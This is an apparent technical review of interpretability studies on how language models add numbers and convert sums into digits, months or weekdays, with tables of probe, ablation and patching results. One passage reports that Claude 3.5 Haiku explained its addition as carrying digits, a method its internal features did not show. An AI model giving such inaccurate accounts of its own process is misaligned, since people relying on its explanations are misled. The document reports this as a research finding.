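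The graph describes a replacement model that imperfectly reproduces the original. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error is 21.7%. The researchers account for this error with error nodes, which feed into later features but whose own inputs are unexplained. The graph also doesn't explain why the attention heads attend to particular tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

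A transcoder may also divide a computation differently from the original network. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested this on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. Some of the most influential transcoder features instead simply favoured large numbers, and one could raise the score of 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire picked these features from the graph of a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference between the features and the neurons.

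Addition suits the method unusually well because the researchers can plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to the sum produces diagonal stripes, and one that responds to the operands' last digits produces a grid. The researchers also used the plots to correct their labels. From text examples alone, they had thought a feature for "6 plus 9" responded to any sum ending in 5.

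### How the model gets from 36+59 to 95

The graph for 36+59 contains two main paths, which run in parallel at the = sign:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Both operands (lookup) | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a medium-precision path. The paths feed into late features for sums ending in 95. Together with the rough estimate, these features raise the score of 95.

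An estimate of 92 is good enough here because 95 is the closest number to it that ends in 5. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the answer could be wrong by 10, the kind of mistake GPT-J often makes. The model estimates the whole sum, so here too it doesn't need a separate carry.

The lookup features resemble entries in a memorized addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the transcoder needs them. A feature that first combines the operands receives an input of roughly u(a) + v(b), one term for each operand, and is active only if this total exceeds a threshold. Suppose one such feature responded to every sum ending in 5. Then u(6) + v(9) and u(7) + v(8) would both exceed the threshold. The same four terms make up u(6) + v(8) and u(7) + v(9), so at least one of these totals would exceed it too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 14 or 16. Separate features for 6 +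 9 and 7 + 8 avoid this problem, and a later feature can add their outputs. The gated neurons of Llama models multiply two such totals, so this restriction doesn't apply to them.

### Interventions, and the model's own explanation

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in the original model, setting each group to the negative of its normal value. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if both operands ended in 9. However, suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the exact digits may mean little. Suppressing the rough-size features of the operands weakened the features for "near 92" but did not affect the last-digit path.

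Interventions further along the paths made the answer less precise. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 + 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5, and suppressing the late feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

These results are good evidence that the model treats size and last digit separately, but weaker evidence for each arrow in the graph, because the procedure almost guarantees that changing one feature has the predicted direct effect on the next. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, when setting them to zero should have been enough, and they suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism.

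Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of the method the model had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to calculate them through a separate process. Asking a model how it turns a number into digits is therefore not a reliable way to learn how it does so.

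The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted token. Most of its influence went through the later features for the sum, which is relevant to whether the model has a conversion step.

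### Heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by studying the model's own neurons, which avoids the problems of a replacement model. They gave Llama-3-8B problems such as 226−68=, with operands from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations, and used activation patching to find which components affect the answer. As in GPT-J, a few attention heads carry information about the inputs to the = sign, and the MLP layers do most of the remaining computation.

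This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. A score of 1 means that the circuit gives the right answer as high a score, relative to the top token, as the complete model does, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every component fixed at its average. In the MLPs from layer 16 onwards, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness.

A neuron with activity h_n adds h_n · v_n to the residual stream, where v_n is a fixed output vector. One can therefore ask which problems activate the neuron and which number tokens v_n favours. The following examples come from Nikankin and colleagues' appendix:

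| Layer and neuron | Operation | Most active when | Number tokens it favours most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 9208 | addition | the sum is roughly between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| 31, 2919 | addition | the tens digit of the sum is 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| 29, 1647 | subtraction | the result is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| 17, 1463 | addition | an operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979 |

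The neurons in layers 29 and 31 are direct heuristics, which respond to a property of the result and promote tokens with that property. The neuron in layer 17 is an indirect heuristic. It responds to an operand and promotes tokens that reflect that operand more than the answer, so it probably serves mainly to supply information to later layers.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic of this kind. It counted a match when at least 60% of the problems that should activate a neuron were among those that activated it most. The researchers chose the categories by inspecting the plots, so another team might have divided the neurons differently.

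Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics matter. In one, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic, such as those for even first operands. Accuracy on problems to which that heuristic applies fell by 29% on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The drop is limited partly because each answer relies on several heuristics. In the other experiment, they switched off neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to a given problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the applicable heuristics reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined.

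They also compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. In the problems it got wrong, the relevant neurons together added a little less to the score of the right token, even though there were slightly more of them. In this account, the model makes an error when a wrong token scores slightly higher than the right one.

### The same neurons for symbols, code and word problems

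If these neurons responded only to how a problem is written, they should matter less when the same problem is written another way. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each operation, they ranked the neurons in each format by their effect on the answer and kept those that ranked highly in all three.

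They also trained linear probes to predict the answer from the residual stream at the last token. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Format | First layer with probe accuracy above 50% | Best probe accuracy (layer 29) | Multiplication problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 19 | 92.4% | 75.4% |
| Python code | 19 | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Word problems | 19 | 93.3% | 65.3% |

The answer becomes decodable at the same layer in all three formats, even though the model's accuracy on multiplication differs greatly between them. The same is true of the two smaller models, at layer 18 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B. Nikankin and colleagues reported high probe accuracy in Llama-3-8B from layer 16, but they trained their probes on a different set of problems.

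The overlap between formats was largest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed the model's performance. Most of the shared neurons also kept a similar role across formats. For addition, 53.9% received exactly the same set of labels in every format, compared with about 5% when Naganna and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels. For the other three operations, the figure was 20% to 25%.

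Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved when written as code or as a word problem but failed when written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons repaired almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

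The late neurons in the successful run already favour the right token, so copying them into the failed run also copies the answer, which makes the high repair rate less surprising. The experiment shows that a small set of neurons can control the answer regardless of format, but not what went wrong in the failed run. The error could have occurred at an earlier step, such as reading the operands.

### Conversion without a single number?

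The scores themselves can be written neuron by neuron. For operands a and b, the late neurons directly add

Σ_n h_n(a, b) · (w_t · v_n)

to the score of token t, where w_t is the token's row in the unembedding. Whether this counts as conversion depends on what the activities h_n respond to.

On one reading, these models have no complete internal number to convert into digits. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the problem and raises the scores of matching tokens, and the number 95 first appears as a whole in the final scores. The Haiku features support this view, since Ameisen and colleagues found almost none that represent the complete answer before the last layers. The lookup feature for 6 + 9 even raises the scores of tokens ending in 5 directly, without an intermediate feature for the sum.

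On the other reading, the sum over neurons is the conversion step, described in small pieces. Many late neurons respond to the result r = a + b, whichever operands produced it. For those neurons h_n(a, b) is simply a function f_n(r), and their joint contribution becomes

Σ_n f_n(r) · (w_t · v_n).

This formula takes a number r and returns a score for each token, as a conversion step must. No single neuron identifies r, but each circle in a helix also gives only a partial clue. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons in GPT-J too, so the heuristic and helix descriptions may partly cover the same neurons.

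The second reading fits most of the evidence better. Among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three formats, the most common labels for addition in Llama-3-8B describe the result's digits, remainders and range. In the *Polymer* example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup feature acted mostly through later features for the sum. Haiku can also use a result without printing it. For the Python line "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly predicts 27, and its features for 4 + 5 feed into the multiplication. But those features also push towards printing 9, so holding a result and printing it are not fully separate in this model.

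The choice of method also makes partial clues more likely to appear. A transcoder's training rewards explanations in which few features are active at once, and a smooth circle is easy to break up into many narrow features, each covering a short arc. Studying single neurons has a similar limitation, because a helix spread across thousands of neurons is not visible in any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and they consider the helix account complementary to theirs. The accounts still differ in at least one way, because some important Haiku features respond to numbers that begin with 9 or 95, and waves do not describe these features well.

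The probe results also fit both readings. A linear probe with one output for each possible answer has the same form as the unembedding, so it can add up partial clues just as the last layer does. High accuracy at layer 19 therefore shows that the clues together identify the answer, but not whether the model has already combined them.

A more informative test would be to look for a layer where the state already determines the whole answer but has little direct effect on the token scores. Such a layer should exist if there is a separate conversion step. If each clue instead affects the token scores directly, the scores should begin to change as soon as the clues appear.

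Studies of how the neurons work together also suggest that the heuristics are more organized than an unordered bag. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to call them a graph of heuristics, because operand features feed lookup features, which feed features of the sum. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons in Llama-3-8B that each control mainly one digit of the answer, and they argue that the model has more structure than a set of heuristics. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 addition neurons in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, which fall into clusters that each compute the sum for one period. The individual neurons have simple response patterns, as in the heuristic account, and together they write periodic features of a single sum, as in the helix account.

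## Llama-3.1-8B: one sum turned into a number, a month or a weekday

Feucht and colleagues found those 28 neurons while studying calendar questions, which separate a result from its written form better than plain sums do. When Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?", it first forms the sum 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turns it into February. In 17+35=, the sum and the output token are both 52, so it is hard to tell whether a state holds the sum or is already selecting the output. The word problems and code that Naganna and colleagues used have the same problem, because they also end in a number token.

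### The circle of months

An earlier paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arrange the months, and also the weekdays, in a circle at the token that names the month or day. In the early layers, moving the state to another month's place on the circle changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole state. This suggested a different method, in which the model moves around the circle and goes directly from August to February when adding six months. If so, questions that run past December should be no harder than others.

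Feucht and colleagues asked much harder questions about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles. They numbered both January and Monday as 1.

| Task | Problems | Accuracy when the sum stays within one cycle | Accuracy when it goes beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours (24-hour clock) | 1,152 | 100% | 60.6% |

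The model solved 97.2% of plain additions with numbers from 1 to 100. On month questions, its accuracy fell from 68.1% in the second year to 30.8% in the third. It did even worse when the question stated the modulus, as in "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?"

### Two inputs before MLP 18, one result after it

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find causal subspaces at the answer position for the starting point, the offset and the result. In one example, the prompt is "two months after April" and the donor is "six months after October". The table gives the month that each swap should produce in this example, and the interchange accuracy for all four tasks.

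| Swapped part | Where | Predicted month | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | before MLP 18 | December | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
| Offset | before MLP 18 | October | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
| Result | after MLP 18 | April | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. The offset reaches the answer position at about layer 15, and the starting month arrives shortly afterwards. Swapping the starting month after MLP 18 succeeds about 80 percentage points less often than swapping it before. This is good evidence that MLP 18 combines the two inputs in calendar questions. The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where neither operand could be swapped cleanly even before MLP 18, perhaps because the model had already partly combined them.

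These swaps do not show whether the result after layer 18 is represented as 14 or as February, since either would lead to the same answer. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle of months at the answer position and could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five directions along which the states vary most, so they could have missed a fainter circle. Swapping results between different tasks tests this more directly.

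### The same 14 in two kinds of prompt

In one experiment, Feucht and colleagues ran an addition such as 6+8= and copied its result into a calendar prompt, using the result subspaces of both tasks together. If the model normally holds a number at this point in a calendar prompt, later layers should convert the copied 14 into February. At layer 18, the model gave the matching month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, it did about as well as it normally does on questions with sums of that size, and it did not print the number 14.

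The opposite experiment copied the result of a months question into an addition prompt. The model then printed the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high. Questions with the same answer but different sums still produced different numbers. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but in the addition prompt the model printed 3 for one and 15 for the other. The swap never made any month more likely.

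The copied coordinates therefore lead to 14 in one prompt and February in another, depending on the rest of the state. If they acted directly on the token scores, copying them from an addition should favour the token 14 in every prompt. A separate conversion step would explain why a layer can fix the answer without yet favouring its token. The evidence for such a step is clearer here than in GPT-J or Claude 3.5 Haiku.

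Both stages are visible in the hours task, because its sums and answers are both numbers. For 12 hours after 18:00, the sum is 30 and the answer is 06. When Feucht and colleagues copied such results into addition prompts, the model printed the sum if the results came from the middle layers and the hour if they came from late layers.

Feucht and colleagues call the answers that are 100 too high echoes. The result of "six months after August" raised the probability of both 14 and 114, and sometimes 114 came out ahead. The periods of the model's circles all divide 100, so 14 and 114 tie, just as 52 and 152 do in the cosine example. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit undetermined because such small sums never require one. Counting echoes as successes is reasonable when testing whether the prompt holds the last two digits of the sum, but generous when testing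 whether it holds the complete number.

Weekday sums came out 4 too high in addition prompts, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues allowed for this shift when they copied sums into weekday questions, but in a later experiment they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. Ignoring multiples of ten, the two numberings agree only for Saturday and Sunday. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering after seeing the results, the weekday task is weaker evidence for a shared sum than the other two tasks.

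### Steering along the circles

The swaps move a subspace without identifying what is in it. To test whether periodic features carry the sum, Feucht and colleagues used their sine and cosine probes for plain addition to change the answers to calendar questions. For a target sum m and each period T, they changed the state h at layer 18 to

h' = h + (α·r·sin(2πm/T) − s)·w_sin + (α·r·cos(2πm/T) − c)·w_cos.

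Here s and c are the outputs of the two probes, w_sin and w_cos are their directions scaled to length one, and r = √(s² + c²) is the state's distance from the centre of the circle. With α = 1, the formula would move the state to the angle for m without changing its distance from the centre. For instance, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, and steering it to 6 should make the model answer June.

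Averaged over all prompts, the steered model favoured the intended answer in every task. The probes weren't trained on any calendar questions, so this result supports the idea that the tasks share their periodic features. But Feucht and colleagues used α = 10, which places the state ten times as far from the centre as normal. Such a state doesn't occur in ordinary use, and it may change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally take. If the circles held everything that later layers use, changing the angle at normal size should have been enough. More likely, other directions still encoded the old sum, and the large α was needed to outweigh them.

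Even at this strength, steering was unreliable on individual prompts. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* presents the steering as proof that the network uses the circles, but says in a footnote that the story is "compelling, but incomplete". The swaps between tasks are better evidence that the tasks share one sum, because they used states at their natural size.

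### The 28 neurons

To find out how MLP 18 computes the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the result subspace for addition. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, were above it. With the same test, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

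The neurons fall into six groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the period-5 group, for example, a neuron's activity repeats whenever the sum grows by 5, and the neuron writes to the circle with period 5. Each group adds remainders for its own period. For 6 + 8, the period-5 group has to turn remainders of 1 and 3 into 4, and the period-10 group has to turn 6 and 8 into 4.

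Llama's gated MLPs help with this step because each neuron multiplies two values, one of which is called the gate. In calendar tasks, many of the 28 neurons take one value mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the offset. For example, one period-5 neuron has a gate that responds to hours divisible by 5, while its other value responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron outputs an arrow on the period-5 circle whose length depends on the product. Together, the arrows from all the neurons in the group add up to an arrow that points roughly at the remainder of the sum. This comes closer to showing the multiplication in the Clock algorithm than the work on GPT-J did, although at most 17 of the 28 neurons divide their inputs this way. In plain addition, both values of every neuron depend on both operands.

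Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on these 28 neurons, by setting them to zero, and how well it performs with them alone, by setting all the other neurons in MLP 18 to zero.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in MLP 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Months, offsets 13 to 24 | 64.9% | 23.6% | 70.8% |
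| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The 28 neurons account for most of MLP 18's contribution to these tasks. They don't do all of the addition, since the model stays well above chance without them and both tests left every other layer intact. With only the 28 active, most of the new addition errors came from pairs of large numbers. The threshold may therefore have excluded some neurons with long periods, which would matter most for large sums.

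Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. One is active when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one, and the other when two even numbers add up to an even one. They push the state in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two neurons, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, as the cosine example predicts for the loss of period 2.

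It is somewhat surprising that a small set of neurons has such clear roles, because researchers have long considered single neurons poor units of analysis, since they respond to many unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that features matching a single neuron account for roughly half of all feature activity in the later layers. Descriptions based on neurons may therefore overlap considerably with those based on transcoder features, such as the ones in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

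### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues show that later layers map the sum to a month, but they leave the analysis of how this happens to future work. The conversion step in this model is therefore still almost entirely unexplained, although its location is well established.

A calculation like the one for 52 suggests that the step is harder than choosing a number token. The weights are again equal for simplicity. Suppose the sum is 14 and every number n receives the score

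s(n) = Σ cos(2π(n − 14)/T), summed over T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100.

Among the numbers up to 24, 14 scores 6 and the next best are 12 and 16 with 3.27. Now let each month's score be the total for its two numbers in that range:

| Month | Its numbers | Their scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2 and 14 | 0.48 + 6.00 | 6.48 |
| April | 4 and 16 | 3.12 + 3.27 | 6.39 |
| December | 12 and 24 | 3.27 + 3.12 | 6.39 |

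February still has the highest score, but its lead has shrunk from 2.73 to about 0.1, so a little noise in the circles could produce the wrong month. Other weights might widen the gap, but a month's score should repeat every 12 numbers, and of these six waves only the one with period 2 does. The later layers probably need a non-linear step, such as neurons that respond only when the sum is close to 14 and then raise February's score. With sums up to 36, each month would need three such cases, which may be one reason accuracy falls from year to year.

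Some of the model's mistakes also seem to arise at this step. Feucht and colleagues took months questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied its internal results into addition prompts. In 63% of these interventions, the model then gave the correct sum. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could name the wrong month while holding the correct sum of 30. The rate is about the same for months questions in general, so the model does not seem to lack the correct sum more often when it answers wrongly.

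A follow-up study by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, complicates this explanation. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 months questions with sums up to 96, and it solved 36.3%. They then trained a small addition to the weights of one MLP at a time, using only questions with sums up to 24. Training MLPs up to about layer 14 helped, and for a range of these layers it raised accuracy on sums of 25 to 36 from 27.8% to at least 95%. Training later MLPs made no meaningful difference, although changing one after layer 18 should help if the errors arise when the model maps the sum to a month.

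Layer 14 comes just before attention copies the offset to the answer position, so the training may improve how the model represents the words of the question. A cleaner input could then let an unchanged conversion step succeed. This would fit the calculation above, in which a slightly inaccurate sum is accurate enough to print 14 but not to choose between February and April. It may also be that a small change to one late MLP cannot repair a conversion that several layers share.

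Todd and colleagues found that training had made the circles for the sum more regular, so they tried training the circles directly. They rewarded the model only for placing the starting month and the offset at the correct angles at layer 18, not for correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers. But copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. When they copied the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, they recovered most of the gain. Something outside the known circles must therefore help the model reach the right month. They copied the circles for the two inputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether more regular circles for the sum would help on their own.

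### Number words, other questions and other models

A model may also have to give a sum in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the same problems in digits and in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Each prompt contained a solved example in the same format, so the models presumably had to answer word problems in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

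For each model, de Varda and colleagues identified the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for arithmetic problems written in digits. When a problem written in words barely involved these neurons, the model almost always got it wrong. When it did involve them, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. A shared adder followed by an unreliable conversion into words would produce this pattern, but so would errors in reading the number words. The study does not separate these two explanations.

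The detailed evidence that a model computes a sum before turning it into a number, a month or a weekday comes only from Llama-3.1-8B, and it may not hold for other models, even closely related ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic, a linear probe at the answer position could recover the last digit of each operand but could barely recover the last digit of the sum.

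Feucht and colleagues also asked only about moving forward in time. They did not test questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or how many months separate July from September, which may require a different calculation. Accuracy on forward questions also depends heavily on the wording. Llama-3.1-8B got 81.3% right in the standard form with offsets of up to 12 months, but only 18.8% when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy for that wording too, to 13.2%, so the model still seems to use the same adder there.

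## Llama-3-8B: separate digits inside a single-token answer

Llama 3 writes 453 as one token, so it could in principle choose that token without separating the 4, the 5 and the 3. Several studies have nevertheless found decimal digits in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model in the calendar experiments. If the result is already in digits, the model would have to merge three digits into one token, instead of finding the token that matches its positions on several circles, as GPT-J does.

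Training text gives a model some reason to learn digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that 911 can be a quantity or just a string of symbols. The researchers asked language models how similar the two integers in a pair are. A mixture of two measures described the answers well: the numerical difference between the integers, and the number of characters one has to change to turn one numeral into the other. Cacioli found that Llama 3's hidden states shift between 9 and 10 about as much as they do in models that use an extra token for 10, although Llama 3 has a single token for each number.

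### Errors and circles for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that Llama-3-8B makes. When the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to output 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Levy and Geva argue that if a model computed with the numbers' values, its errors would form a bell curve around the right answer.

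That argument is inconclusive, because a model that adds on circles also makes errors of exactly 10, as the cosine example showed. Their second test is harder to explain by size alone. They asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was right in 94% of cases when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If it compared sizes, it should have done best when the hundreds differed.

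Levy and Geva then trained probes on the hidden states of numbers up to 2,000, with each number alone in the prompt. For a digit d in base b, a linear probe had to output the point

[cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)].

The angle of each probe's output gives one digit, and one probe per digit position is enough to reconstruct the number. The table shows the share of held-out numbers for which the probes recovered every digit correctly, both averaged over all layers from the third onwards and at the best layer. Mistral 7B, which has a token for each digit, is included for comparison.

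| Base | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2000 (the whole number on one circle) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Base 10 clearly stands out about equally in both models, so the digits in Llama-3-8B do not come from its tokenizer. Levy and Geva conclude that the models represent each digit on its own circle rather than the number's value directly.

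### Can a probe distinguish digits from a helix?

The units-digit circle is the same thing as the periodic feature with period 10. The tens-digit circle also closely resembles a feature the helix already has, the circle with period 100. The difference is that the period-100 angle grows smoothly with the number, while the tens-digit angle stays constant for ten numbers and then jumps. A linear probe can rotate a circle by a fixed angle, and a rotation of 16.2° makes the two match as closely as possible:

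| Number | Tens digit | Angle on the tens-digit circle | Angle on the period-100 circle, rotated by 16.2° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 180° | 163.8° |
| 52 | 5 | 180° | 171.0° |
| 57 | 5 | 180° | 189.0° |
| 59 | 5 | 180° | 196.2° |
| 60 | 6 | 216° | 199.8° |

The boundary between the digits 5 and 6 is at 198°, so the smooth circle gives the right tens digit every time, although 59 and 60 are each only 1.8° from the boundary. A circle with period 1,000 gives the hundreds digit in the same way. If every angle had a random error with a standard deviation of 2°, a probe would get the units, tens and hundreds digits all right for about 92% of numbers, but it would find the exact position on a circle of 2,000 numbers less than 4% of the time. These rates are close to what Levy and Geva measured, so their probes cannot show whether the model stores digits or smooth circles with decimal periods.

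Later work also contradicts the claim that the value itself is missing. A single circle with 2,000 positions is a poor way to look for it, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) instead used a probe that combines many waves to score every number from 0 to 999. With the embeddings of Llama 3 and most other models tested, it almost perfectly recovered numbers that it had not seen in training. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended this to the hidden states of six models reading ordinary text. Probe accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and the main exceptions were the first and last layers. A probe can therefore recover either the digits or the whole number from the same vectors.

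Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as 375+0= and reversed the coordinates of one digit at layer 3, which should shift that digit by five. Reversing the tens digit, for example, should produce 325. The model printed exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens. About half the answers were close to the intended one. Random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles have some effect. But Levy and Geva had to multiply the reversed coordinates by 19 to get it, and most edits still didn't produce the exact number.

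All of these probes concern numbers that the model reads. They do not show how the model represents a sum it has just computed, and that representation is what it converts into written digits.

### Neurons for the units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues looked at the computation of the sum itself. They gave Llama-3-8B 1,000 three-digit additions without carries and grouped them by the two digits in one column. For instance, 347+231 and 217+651 belong together in the units column because both require 7 + 1. They then gave each MLP neuron a Fisher score for that column:

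F = Σ_c N_c(μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c N_c σ_c²

Here c is a pair of digits, N_c is the number of problems with that pair, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on those problems, and μ is the neuron's mean activity over all problems. The score is high if the neuron's activity depends mostly on the digits in that column. Neurons that score above a threshold form the circuit for the column.

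To test a circuit, the researchers copied its activity from one problem into another, from layer 15 or 16 through layer 24. For example, they copied the units circuit's activity from 261+512=773 into 347+231=578. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the model should print 573. The table gives the share of additions for which the model switched to exactly the intended number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
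|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These results show that one can often change a single digit of an answer that the model prints as one token, but the separation is only partial. In Llama-3-8B, copying the units circuit lowered the original answer's probability by 78.9 percentage points and raised the intended answer's by only 30.9. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained about 18 points, and the remaining 30 went to numbers with at least one digit that matches neither answer. For each circuit, Baeumel and colleagues report results from the most successful of seven thresholds, which makes the results look somewhat better than a threshold fixed in advance would.

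The circuits are also very large. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers belong to a circuit, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in each late layer. Many of the neurons in these circuits probably vary with a digit but do little to determine it.

### Swaps that introduce a carry

The most informative experiment for comparing digits with circles involves a carry. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit's activity from 347+415=762 into 347+231=578. In the first sum, the units column produces a 2 and a carry. The model should therefore print 582 if the circuit controls both the digit and the carry, and 572 if it controls only the digit. Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained the most probability, and answers like 582 gained much less.

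Under the helix account, by contrast, if the swap changed the last digit to 2 and left the rough size at 578, the model should slightly prefer 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is. Over all the digit combinations that produce a carry, each kind of answer is the closer one equally often, so neither should have a clear advantage. Neither should have one when the tens are swapped either. After a swap from 347+482=829, the candidates 528 and 628 are equally far from 578, but answers like 528 gained more. Both results favour separate digits over a rough size combined with remainders.

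The carry must then come from somewhere else. In *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025), linear probes on the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B detected carries in all three columns almost perfectly by layer 19. Other components might therefore compute the carry separately and add it to the next column, but the probes do not show that the model uses the carry information.

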